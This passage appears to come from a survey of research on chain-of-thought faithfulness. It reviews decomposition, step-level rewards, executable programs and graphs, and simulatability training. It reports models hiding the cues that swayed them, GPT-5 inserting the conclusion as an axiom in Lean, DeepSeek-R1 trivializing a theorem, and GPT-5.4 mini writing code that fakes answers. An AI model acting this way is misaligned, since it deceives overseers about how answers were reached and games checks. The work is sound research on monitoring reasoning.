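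Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied faithfulness directly in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using prompts with worked examples and no training. For example, the model splits the question of whether The Shins formed before Paramore into subquestions about when each band formed, and answers 1996 and 2004. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it writes all of this in one pass. In *factored decomposition*, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question, and a final prompt combines the answers.

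They tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, with 1,200 questions from four datasets:

| | Ordinary chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncated reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that change after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

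Chain-of-thought decomposition, which splits a question into subquestions, tripled the effect of planted mistakes on the model's answer, so the answer depended more on the written reasoning (causal faithfulness). But it also made the model more likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion, and the researchers never saw the reasoning mention the suggestion. Using subquestions can therefore improve causal faithfulness while making the reasoning a less accurate account of why the model gave its answer (explanatory faithfulness).

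Factored decomposition did better on both, probably because the model answers each subquestion in a fresh context. If that context contains only the question of when Paramore formed, the user's suggestion is absent and cannot bias the subanswer. This method resembles masking or deleting the question, and it also reduces accuracy somewhat. The isolation is incomplete, because the final prompt includes the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also occasionally saw subanswers that supported several options, and the model then chose among them without giving a reason.

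### Step rewards for supported reasoning

Several methods from 2026 reward steps for being faithful as well as correct. Most of them call a step "faithful" if the supplied documents or evidence support it, rather than if it matches the model's computation.

*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a given context, includes an experiment that trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training on the task score alone improved the smallest model's score but lowered the share of its steps that were supported, from 67.7% to 63.6% according to a Qwen judge and from 68.2% to 64.8% according to a Gemma judge. Adding a process reward model trained on the benchmark's step labels improved both the task score and the share of supported steps compared with task reward alone. The judges come from different model families, so their agreement makes it less likely that the model merely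 learned to produce steps that one judge rates highly.

*FaithRL* (2026) reports a larger change, with the share of steps strictly supported by evidence rising from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. Ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes another method with the same name, which combines two signals. A process reward model scores each sentence when the final answer is correct. When a detector finds an unsupported sentence, the program also cuts the reasoning there and has the model continue from the supported sentences before it. Comparing continuations that share a beginning shows which next sentences lead to better results, providing a step-level signal without further labels.

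Rewarding a model for reasoning steps that a supplied document supports helps readers who check the steps against the document, but it doesn't establish that the model used the document. Suppose a model remembers from its original training that a company was founded in 1998, and the document gives the same year. The step "The company was founded in 1998" counts as supported even if the document had no influence on it. If the document gave a different year, the model might still answer 1998. Testing this requires changing the document or the step and running the model again.

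### Steps that the answer does not need

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, test whether answers depend on individual steps. They remove one sentence of the reasoning at a time, show the model the question with the remaining sentences, and ask for the answer. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also show each sentence by itself with the question, and *sufficiency* is the share of sentences that lead back to the original answer. Their overall score is

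$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}),$$

where SLRC stands for Step-Level Reasoning Capacity. If removing two of six sentences changes the answer and one sentence by itself recovers it, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28.

They ran the test on 16 models through their public interfaces, with up to 500 examples per task. Six of the models show the range, on sentiment classification of reviews and on the GSM8K math problems:

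| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, math | Sufficiency, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

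Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when it neither improves accuracy nor contains necessary steps, as with GPT-5.4's reasoning about reviews. They call it scaffolding when it improves accuracy but few individual steps are necessary. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the math problems without reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing a sentence from its reasoning almost never changed its answer.

The low necessity scores are good evidence that these models can do without almost any single sentence, but weaker evidence that they don't use their reasoning. In the baker problem, removing "3 × 12 = 36" leaves "36 − 20 = 16", which still contains the 36 and the answer. Removing the second step leaves an easy subtraction. Necessity is therefore 0%, sufficiency is probably 100% and SLRC is 0, even for a model that worked out the answer in those two steps. Kimi's results look like the same effect on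 a larger scale, since its reasoning raises accuracy by 94 points and so clearly affects its answers.

Basu and Chakraborty answer this objection with a bound. They argue that if a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, necessity is at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply an absurd 1,000 routes or more. But the bound actually implies *at most* 1,000 routes, and two are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because removing a step always leaves one intact. Their experiment with artificial reviews also suggests that redundancy matters. For three of the models, necessity was 3% to 18% when a single keyword revealed the sentiment, and 28% to 35% when the review contained conflicting signals.

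The high scores are doubtful for a different reason. The sufficiency prompt includes the review, and there are only two possible answers, so even a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the program that extracts answers couldn't read one in many of o4-mini's responses and counted those responses as changed. This had already happened once in the study, and correcting the program lowered Claude's necessity score on a news classification task from 73% to 3.5%.

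That also weakens the paper's main explanation, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes steps matter. GPT-OSS-120B, which Young lists as trained with reinforcement learning, had a necessity of only 0.3% on reviews and 10.9% on math. Basu and Chakraborty themselves cite work by Han and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning on correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

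### Asking for necessary steps, and rewarding them

When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, the model wrote more about the importance of its steps, but its answers depended on each step about as little as before. On 100 reviews, necessity was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% for the standard prompt. That difference is within the noise, since their other measurements of this model with a standard prompt gave 10.8% and 11.9%. A prompt to go through the sentiment indicators one by one raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

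Their proposed cure is to train on the test. In Contrastive Step Reinforcement, the program drops a random step, rewards the model if the answer changes and penalizes it if the answer stays the same. A second version adds a constraint meant to guarantee that necessity never falls too low during training:

$$V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(a \mid p, c) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(a \mid p, c_{-i})\big)\right] \geq V_{\min},$$

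where $c_{-i}$ is the reasoning without step $i$.

There is very little evidence that this method works. Basu and Chakraborty trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 math problems and report an average reward of −0.129, compared with −0.343 for training on correctness alone. They did not measure step necessity after training. The constraint also guarantees nothing, because they set $V_{\min}$ to −0.05 and a KL divergence can never be negative. $V$ stayed at about 0.0000035, so dropping a step had almost no effect on the model's answers. They describe the experiment as preliminary and call for larger tests.

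Rewarding necessity could also make explanations worse. If response A in the baker problem ended with "Check: 16 + 20 = 36", the extra line would help a reader, but the reward would penalize it because the model could reach the same answer without it. A model could also earn the reward by changing its answer whenever its reasoning looks incomplete. That would make the model more fragile without making its explanations more accurate.

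### Fine-tuning on selected or structured reasoning

A gentler approach is to have the model write a lot of reasoning, keep the most faithful examples and fine-tune on them. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, selected examples with a version of the early answering test that uses the probability of the final answer. In the strictest variant, the model wrote ten chains per question, and the researchers kept the most faithful chain for each question and then the most faithful of those. They measured the results with the same test, on algebra word problems (AQuA) and the LogiQA logic questions:

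| Training data | GPT-3.5, AQuA | GPT-3.5, LogiQA | Llama 3 8B, AQuA | Llama 3 8B, LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| All of the model's own reasoning | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| The most faithful reasoning | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Training on reasoning produced a large gain only for GPT-3.5 on LogiQA, and most of that gain appeared without any selection. For Llama on the same questions, training on selected reasoning did slightly worse than training on unselected reasoning, and both did much worse than training on answers alone. It is hard to see how training without any reasoning could make reasoning more faithful, so the 0.65 for answer-only training casts doubt on the measure as well as the method. *FaithCoT-Bench* also found that early answering is a poor guide to whether an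 individual chain is faithful, so selecting chains by this score may not have selected faithful ones.

Ley and colleagues also tried showing the models faithful examples in the prompt, which usually raised the score but often lowered accuracy. Editing the activity of attention heads that seemed related to faithfulness had little effect. They conclude that none of these techniques is sufficient and that the field needs different ones.

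Lin, Sun and Weng (2025) instead change the form of the reasoning. Their method, *FoCus*, lists the conditions in a problem and grounds the reasoning in them. For the baker problem, the list would be three trays, twelve rolls per tray and twenty rolls sold. They generate reasoning in this form with a two-stage pipeline, then fine-tune the model on it. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they report maximum improvements in average faithfulness across four reasoning benchmarks of between 22.95% and 31.05%, compared with the original models and with prompting.

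A list of conditions makes omissions easier to notice. If the list left out the twenty rolls sold, a reader could notice before following any arithmetic. But the model can still read the whole prompt when it answers, so it can use a cue that isn't on the list or ignore the list.

Wang and colleagues retested FoCus as a comparison for CASE, and the gains mostly disappeared. On ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA, FoCus scored higher than the untrained model on their overall faithfulness measure in four of nine combinations of model and dataset. It scored lower in all three combinations with the DeepSeek reasoning model. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, FoCus averaged 0.328, below the untrained models' 0.366. A variant of Ley and colleagues' method averaged 0.310, but it kept all reasoning that led to correct answers, without selecting for faithfulness.

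Researchers who promote a rival method have less reason to tune the methods they compare it with. Their score also measures whether answers depend on the reasoning, which may not be what FoCus improves most. Still, structured examples alone do not seem to teach a model to base its answers on its reasoning.

### Correctness, checkability and faithfulness

Labels for correct reasoning do not appear to be a reasonable substitute for labels of faithfulness. Liu and colleagues measured unfaithful dependence, the share of a model's reliance on earlier steps that goes beyond the steps it logically needs. Across five models and three datasets, they found no consistent relationship between this share and whether the answer was correct. Many steps also contribute nothing to the answer. When the researchers deleted all of these steps and had the model answer again, accuracy changed by at most 0.5 percentage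 points in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

They then compared ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions. The standard method trains the model to predict each step $s_i$ from the prompt and all earlier steps. Their version also trains it to predict the step from only the earlier steps that support it, $\sigma(s_i)$:

$$L = -\sum_i \Big[(1 - \alpha)\log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid p, s_{<i}) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid p, \sigma(s_i))\Big].$$

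The final answer counts as the last step, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the second term. A joint version first deletes the steps that don't contribute to the final answer.

| Training | Accuracy, MATH | Unfaithful dependence, MATH | Unfaithful dependence, Omni-MATH-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 17.3% | 22.1% |
| Standard | 78.2% | 19.8% | 22.1% |
| With the support term | 78.5% | 19.7% | 21.8% |
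| Joint version | 78.8% | 18.3% | 20.9% |

On MATH, a set of competition math problems, standard training made the model more accurate but less faithful. The support term alone barely changed that. The joint version recovered more than half of the lost faithfulness, but the model was still slightly less faithful than before training. The standard errors were about 0.6 points, so even this recovery is uncertain.

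The case for step supervision is therefore strongest for correctness, including whether the evidence supports each step. It probably also makes reasoning easier to check, because a reader can verify a subanswer or a listed condition separately, but these studies did not measure how many errors readers catch. The clearest gain in faithfulness came from factored decomposition, which used no step labels and worked by limiting the context available to the model while it answered each subquestion.

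## Supervising reasoning written as programs or graphs

Factored decomposition still lets the model write the final answer, so anything in the last prompt can influence it. A stricter approach gives that step to a separate program. The model translates the question into code, logical statements or a graph of calculations, and an executor, such as a Python interpreter, computes the answer. If $g$ is what the model writes and $E$ is the executor, then

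$$a = E(g).$$

The executor doesn't see the question, so the prompt can affect the answer only through the written structure $g$. Given $g$, the answer is therefore independent of the prompt. CASE tries to teach this condition, but here it holds by construction, however the developer trained the model.

### From question to executed answer

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this design with worked examples in the prompt and no training. In one of their questions, a parking lot has 3 cars, 2 more arrive, and the task is to find how many there are now. The model splits the question into subquestions, notes what each one depends on, and writes code for each. The result might look like this:

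```python
# 1. How many cars are there at the start? (given: 3 cars)
cars_at_start = 3
# 2. How many cars arrive? (given: 2 more cars)
cars_arriving = 2
# 3. How many cars are there now? (depends on 1 and 2)
total = cars_at_start + cars_arriving
```

The interpreter skips the lines that begin with #, stores the two numbers, adds them and returns 5. If someone changes the 3 to a 4, it will return 6, whereas a model that writes its own answer after ordinary reasoning might still give 5.

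With Codex, an OpenAI model for code, this method solved 72.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 63.3% for an ordinary chain of thought. When Lyu and colleagues removed the interpreter and had Codex write the answer after its program, accuracy fell by 50.8 points. Codex could evidently write many correct programs that it couldn't work through itself. On StrategyQA, the method did worse than an ordinary chain of thought (63.0% against 72.5%). StrategyQA questions depend more on recalling facts than on calculation, and Codex often wrote invalid code in Datalog, the logic language used for them.

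The guarantee covers the code but not the comments. Removing the comments made little difference to accuracy on three of the four datasets tested, and a comment could describe a different calculation from the line below it without changing the answer. A reader who doesn't know Python would rely on the comments and could be misled about how the program reached its answer.

Executed reasoning can also be faithful but wrong. Codex correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but one of its steps was the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. *Logic-LM* (2023), which translates problems and sends them to logic solvers, describes the reasoning as faithful if the translation is correct. The solver's part doesn't seem to need that condition, because even a wrong translation shows exactly how the solver reached its answer.

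Some questions are hard to write as programs, such as whether all parts of an aloe vera plant taste good, an example from *FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024). In their method, the model writes a plan, then a program in the logic language Prolog, and then simulates running that program in text, where it can fill gaps with common sense. On StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 answered 65.5% of questions correctly with FLARE and 51.5% with Lyu and colleagues' method. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on six of nine tests with Lyu and colleagues' method, probably because its code rarely ran in the required form.

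In exchange, FLARE loses the guarantee that the answer comes from the program, since the model writes the answer itself and can still read the question. To measure faithfulness, Arakelyan and colleagues ran the programs in a real Prolog engine and compared the wording of each real run with that of the model's simulated run. Models with more overlap were also more accurate. But overlap measures how well a model simulates its own code, and a model could simulate the code perfectly and still base its answer on something else. The measure also leaves out the third of programs that didn't run, which were probably written for the questions that fit the format worst.

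### Training models to write executable graphs

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, published in October 2026, train models to write graphs instead of prompting them to. Each node is either a constant or an operation on earlier nodes, and the model writes the graph as a list in JSON, a standard data format. In one of their examples, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells in total. A graph for it could have four nodes:

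| Node | Type | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| april_clips | Constant | 48 | 48 |
| divisor | Constant | 2 | 2 |
| may_clips | Operation | april_clips ÷ divisor | 24 |
| total_clips | Operation | april_clips + may_clips | 72 |

The executor works through the nodes in order, and the value of the last one is the answer.

For the math datasets, GPT-4o wrote the training graphs, and a program executed each graph and compared the result with the known answer. The last node had to be an operation, because otherwise a graph could end in a constant such as 72 and leave the other nodes unused. For two datasets of logical proofs, the researchers converted existing proofs into graphs.

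They first fine-tuned each model on these graphs and then applied GRPO with 16 responses per problem. On math problems the reward has three parts:

$$R = S_{\text{style}} + S_{\text{correct}} + S_{\text{overlap}}.$$

The style term is 2 for a well-formed graph and −2 otherwise. The correctness term is 3 if the executed answer is right, 1 if it is within 10%, and 0.5 if it is within 20%. It is negative if the answer is further off or the graph doesn't run. The overlap term adds a point for each constant and each operation result that also appears in GPT-4o's graph. For proofs, correctness and overlap are replaced by two terms that measure how well the chosen facts and the connections between steps match the reference proof.

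If the table above is the reference, a model that reproduces it earns 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. A graph that adds 72 and 0 also ends in an operation and returns 72, but it earns only 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. So only the reward's overlap term discourages such empty graphs. Removing it left Qwen3-4B's accuracy essentially unchanged (44.0% compared with 43.9%), but accuracy doesn't measure whether empty graphs became more common.

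The researchers trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. GSM8k+ is a version of GSM8K that gives the arithmetic symbols new meanings in each problem, so that remembered answers are wrong. For example, "+" might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2", which would make Natalia's total 70. iGSM consists of artificially generated problems with many irrelevant quantities. The table shows average accuracy over the four models:

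| Dataset | Fine-tuning on written reasoning | Fine-tuning on graphs | Ordinary GRPO | Fine-tuning and GRPO on graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ | 24% | 33% | 8% | 35% |
| iGSM | 49% | 47% | 32% | 59% |
| MATH | 40% | 14% | 61% | 19% |
| Entailment (proofs) | 4% | 9% | 0% | 13% |
| ProofWriter (proofs) | 48% | 48% | 10% | 61% |

Reinforcement learning on graphs improved on graph fine-tuning in every case, but the comparisons with written reasoning are less fair than they look. On GSM8k+, a model can write the same graph as for the original problem because the executor applies the new meanings of the symbols, while a model that reasons in words has to do the unfamiliar arithmetic itself. On the proof datasets, a response counts as correct only if it matches the reference proof, but ordinary GRPO rewarded only the answer and its format. iGSM is the fairest test, although ordinary GRPO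 was a weak baseline there, scoring below models trained to answer with no reasoning (44%). Qwen3-4B's graphs on iGSM were also shorter, averaging 233 tokens compared with 1,423 for its responses after ordinary GRPO.

On MATH, models that reasoned in graphs did far worse than models that reasoned in words. Senatorov and colleagues attribute this partly to memorized solutions, which help a model more when it writes in words. The graph format is probably a larger cause. It allows only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and remainders, so a model that needs to rearrange an equation must do so before it writes the graph.

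### When the model writes the answer itself

Many systems ask a model for a checklist or a rubric and then let the same model state the conclusion. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether the conclusion depends on the structure. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the structure into the answer, so any edit implies exactly one new answer. If a grading rubric changes from true to false on an item worth two points, for instance, the grade should fall by two. They tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and recorded how often the answer matched the model's own structure and how often it matched both that structure and the edited one. These are the averages over the 12 models:

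| Task | Written structure | Matches own structure | Matches before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True/false rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | Answers to yes/no subquestions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against tables | Database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Trace of variable values | 46% | 23% |

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap on program outputs. Its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched both traces only 16%. It could probably work out the output from the program without using the trace.

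Somov and colleagues also replaced wrong structures with the right ones, and most models followed these corrections less often than they followed introduced errors. This suggests that the models weren't ignoring traces only because the traces were false, which would have been sensible. Some of the difference may come from difficulty, because corrections apply only to problems where the model had made a mistake. Still, a teacher who fixes an item in a rubric can't rely on the model to change the grade to match.

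Telling the models that the structure might have been edited, and that the structure takes priority, had inconsistent effects. Training with DPO worked better, using pairs in which the preferred response followed the edited structure and the rejected response kept the original answer. For Qwen3-8B, the share of cases where the answer matched the structure both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 73% on grading and from 30% to 37% on program outputs. On fact-checking, this share fell from 31% to 29% while accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, so the model learned the task without learning to use the checklist. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains on the four tasks ranged from 1 to 12 points.

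Senatorov and colleagues applied the same test to a version of their models that writes an answer after the graph. They added a reward of 3 for a correct answer and another 3 for an answer that matched the executed graph. GRPO raised the share of answers that matched the executed graph both before and after an edit from 21% to 40% on MATH, from 44% to 48% on iGSM and from 49% to 52% on ProofWriter. They conclude that edits change the answer more reliably after reinforcement learning.

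Their detailed results give little support for that. On MATH, GRPO raised the rate at which Llama's answers matched its own graph from 35% to 88%, but the rate at which they matched the edited graph rose only from 45% to 47%. Training mostly taught the model to agree with the graph it had just written, which it could also do by settling on an answer first and writing a graph to fit. The iGSM figures are also inconsistent with the definition. After GRPO, Llama matched its own graph in 97.7% of cases and the edited one in 65.7%, so at least 63.4% must match both, yet the paper gives 50.3%. The researchers may have computed these scores on different sets of problems.

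On GSM8k+, no model matched both graphs. Qwen3-4B's executed graphs were right 44.3% of the time and its written answers 0.2%, but 42.0% of the written answers were correct for the original GSM8K problems. Senatorov and colleagues infer that the model had memorized those answers. It could equally have worked through its own graph with ordinary arithmetic, which would give the original answer whenever the graph was right, or close to 44% of the time. Checking the answers to edited graphs against ordinary arithmetic would distinguish between the two explanations.

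The best remedy is to count only the executor's output as the answer. Somov and colleagues had eight models pass the structure to a tool that applied the rule, and counted the tool's result as the answer. The gap between the two match rates then fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. The main exceptions were small models, with gaps on grading of 26 points for Gemma 2 2B and 18 for Falcon 3 3B. These models often failed to copy the rubric correctly into the tool call. A developer can avoid this copying error by having ordinary software read the structure directly.

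### Questions without an executable form

An executor can only use what the model wrote down, and people leave a lot unstated. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives an example in which the question is whether Harry gains knowledge. The translation omits that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book, so the solver returns "uncertain". It is also unclear what a program would compute to answer whether an apology was sincere.

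Several methods accept a weaker guarantee to cover more questions. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates reasoning steps into logic and identifies the premises they rest on, so that a solver can check the steps and a reader can check the premises. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the logic when a translation contains errors or the question has no unique formal answer. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write its steps in a partly fixed format, which makes likely errors easier to detect. In one use, the model extracts values from clinical notes and calculates with them. An executor could do the calculation, but finding the right values would still depend on how the model reads the notes.

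These methods can make reasoning easier to check, but they don't ensure that the answer comes from it. For open-ended questions, developers still need training that makes the answer depend on the reasoning, or tests of whether it does.

### What the executor leaves unexplained

Even a perfect executor shows only how the answer follows from the structure. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage, where the model writes that structure, "is still opaque". Suppose the clips question also mentions that a professor thinks the answer is 96. A model influenced by this could write a graph that adds 48 and 48, as if Natalia had sold the same number in May. The executor would return 96, and the graph, like the arguing model's argument, would support that answer without showing what influenced the model to choose it.

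Translating a question into a program is probably as vulnerable to unmentioned cues as ordinary written reasoning is. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that a hint's influence on written reasoning usually builds up over many small choices, such as which fact to recall, and translation involves similar choices.

A model can also adjust a translation to make the executor succeed. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. The models had to write the premises as axioms in Lean and then prove or refute the conclusion. Lean checks the proof but not the translation. When the models did both steps in one pass, the study found no systematic cheating, and both models usually admitted failure instead of forcing a proof.

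The results changed when one stage wrote the axioms and a later stage had to use them unchanged. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and more than half the time the added axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both into the same formula, after writing in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Simply comparing the two stages reveals added axioms, but the judge model missed this mistranslation.

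Executing a program doesn't ensure that it works out the answer, either. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) asked three inexpensive models to solve about 1,000 math problems in Java and told them not to insert known answers. Of the 7,593 methods (units of code) that the models wrote, 38.4% made no attempt to compute the answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote one routine that scrambled the problem's number into a plausible-looking result, used it for 792 problems and was never right. The code in such cases accurately shows where the answer came from, so a programmer who read it would see the trick, but a user who knew only that a program had produced the answer would not.

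One advantage of programs over prose is that anyone can run them on other inputs without the model. If April's sales change from 48 to 60, the four-node graph correctly returns 90. A graph that had stored 24 as a constant would return 84, and the graph that adds April's sales to themselves would return 120. This check exposes translations that fit only one set of numbers. It doesn't show why the model chose a translation, so detecting the professor's influence would require removing the remark and having the model write the graph again.

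## Rewarding explanations that predict behavior on changed inputs

Removing a professor's remark from a prompt and rerunning the model shows whether the remark affected the answer. The same experiment can test an explanation in ordinary language. A faithful explanation should let a reader predict the model's answer to the changed prompt, a property researchers call simulatability. Mayne and colleagues measured it in existing models with Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), which a developer can also use as a training reward. The reward requires no access to the model's internal states, and it works for both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought.

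*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation misdescribed how the model decides. If it says they can, the explanation described the model correctly, even though the answer is wrong.

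In tests, explanations from GPT-4 and other models often led to wrong predictions, and an explanation's plausibility did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's answers. Training on human approval may therefore do little to improve simulatability. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model rewrote explanations to make them more fluent, but the rewritten versions did not necessarily help GPT-5 mini predict another model's answers.

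### Explanations that give away the answer

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to train for simulatability, using T5, a small language model that predates chat assistants. The simulator predicted the model's answer to the original, unchanged question, so an explanation could succeed by simply stating the answer. For example, one question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The model explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A simulator can pick the answer from that sentence without learning anything about how the model chose it.

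Hase and colleagues call this leakage. They don't consider it a fault in itself, since they estimate that people's own explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on these commonsense questions. But it can hide how little the rest of the explanation contributes. Their metric, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), therefore sorts explanations into two groups. An explanation belongs to the leaking group ($k = 1$) if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, and otherwise to the non-leaking group ($k = 0$). For each group, the metric averages how much the explanation helps a simulator that also sees the input:

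$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,k_i = k} \Big(\mathbb{1}[a_i \mid p_i, e_i] - \mathbb{1}[a_i \mid p_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1).$$

Here $n_k$ is the size of the group, and $\mathbb{1}[a_i \mid p_i, e_i]$ is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the answer $a_i$ from the input $p_i$ and the explanation $e_i$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 70% to 40%. The overall gain is 24 percentage points, but LAS is zero because it weights the two groups equally.

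The adjustment can reverse the assessment of a model's explanations. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator predicted 93.7% of one model's answers when it had the explanations. But the LAS was −15.8 points, because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator.

Hase and colleagues then trained a model and a simulator together, adding this loss for the explanations:

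$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big(\alpha \log p_\phi(a_i \mid p_i, e_i) - (1-\alpha)\log p_\phi(a_i \mid e_i)\Big),$$

where $p_\phi$ is the probability that the simulator assigns to the model's answer and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term rewards explanations that make the answer predictable together with the input, and the second penalizes explanations that make it predictable by themselves.

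The training had little effect. For one model, the share of commonsense explanations that leaked fell from 86% to 75%. Only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1 on SNLI. A version that used reinforcement learning was unstable.

Crowdworkers also rated explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Preference training with a reward model trained on such ratings would therefore encourage leakage.

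In most later work, the simulator predicts the model's behavior on a different input from the one explained. This removes the simplest kind of leak, because stating the answer to one question doesn't reveal the answer to another.

### Fine-tuning on consistent examples

*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes Llama 2 13B on data in which explanations agree with the answers to related questions. Given a question and an explanation, such as the one about birds, GPT-4 writes further questions whose answers should follow from the explanation. Claude 2 then answers them in line with the explanation.

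They measured consistency as the share of the model's answers to related questions that matched a simulator's predictions based on the explanation. It rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven other datasets it rose from 76.1% to 79.4%, a reported relative gain of 4.5%. Accuracy also improved slightly on average. When Llama 2 generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency still rose by 4.4%, but accuracy fell by 5.4%.

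The method never checks how Llama 2 itself would answer the related questions, so it teaches the model what consistent text looks like without teaching it about its own behavior. In one printed example, the model was asked whether *Age of Ultron* came out after *Winter Soldier*, and it gave the two release years in almost the same words before and after training. The consistency score for that explanation rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model changed its answers to the related questions. That change probably made the model better, but it did not improve the explanation of the model's earlier behavior.

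### Counterfactual Simulation Training

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) measures the model's actual answers. Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST) runs for up to six rounds, usually on 1,000 questions. The main experiments use gpt-oss-120b (an open-weight model from OpenAI) and Qwen3-235B.

CST starts with pairs of inputs, each made up of an original prompt and a counterfactual one. In the first setting, the original prompt contains a cue and the counterfactual is the same question without it. Six cues are used in training, among them a check mark next to an option, a fabricated answer key and a professor's opinion. Six others appear only in tests, including an answer from a Ouija board and a plea from a user whose boss is threatening to fire them. Every question has two options, so if a cue changes the model's answer, the model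 must have chosen the other option without it. In the second setting, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or by asking about a different substance. Hase and Potts keep such a question only if the simulator and the model being trained disagree about its correct answer, so the simulator can't succeed by solving the question itself.

The model then answers both versions. In the cue setting it normally writes one response to the original prompt, and in the generic setting it writes 16.

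The simulator then makes two predictions, one with the reasoning and one without. If $p$, $c$ and $a$ are the original prompt, reasoning and answer, $p'$ and $a'$ are the changed prompt and the model's answer to it, and $g$ is the simulator's prediction, the scores are

$$F_{\text{with}} = \mathbb{1}[g(p, c, a, p') = a'], \qquad F_{\text{without}} = \mathbb{1}[g(p, a, p') = a'].$$

Reasoning counts as faithful if $F_{\text{with}}$ is 1. If $F_{\text{without}}$ is 0 in that case, the reasoning corrected the simulator's wrong prediction, which Hase and Potts call actively helpful. If $F_{\text{with}}$ is 0 and $F_{\text{without}}$ is 1, the reasoning misled the simulator and is actively harmful.

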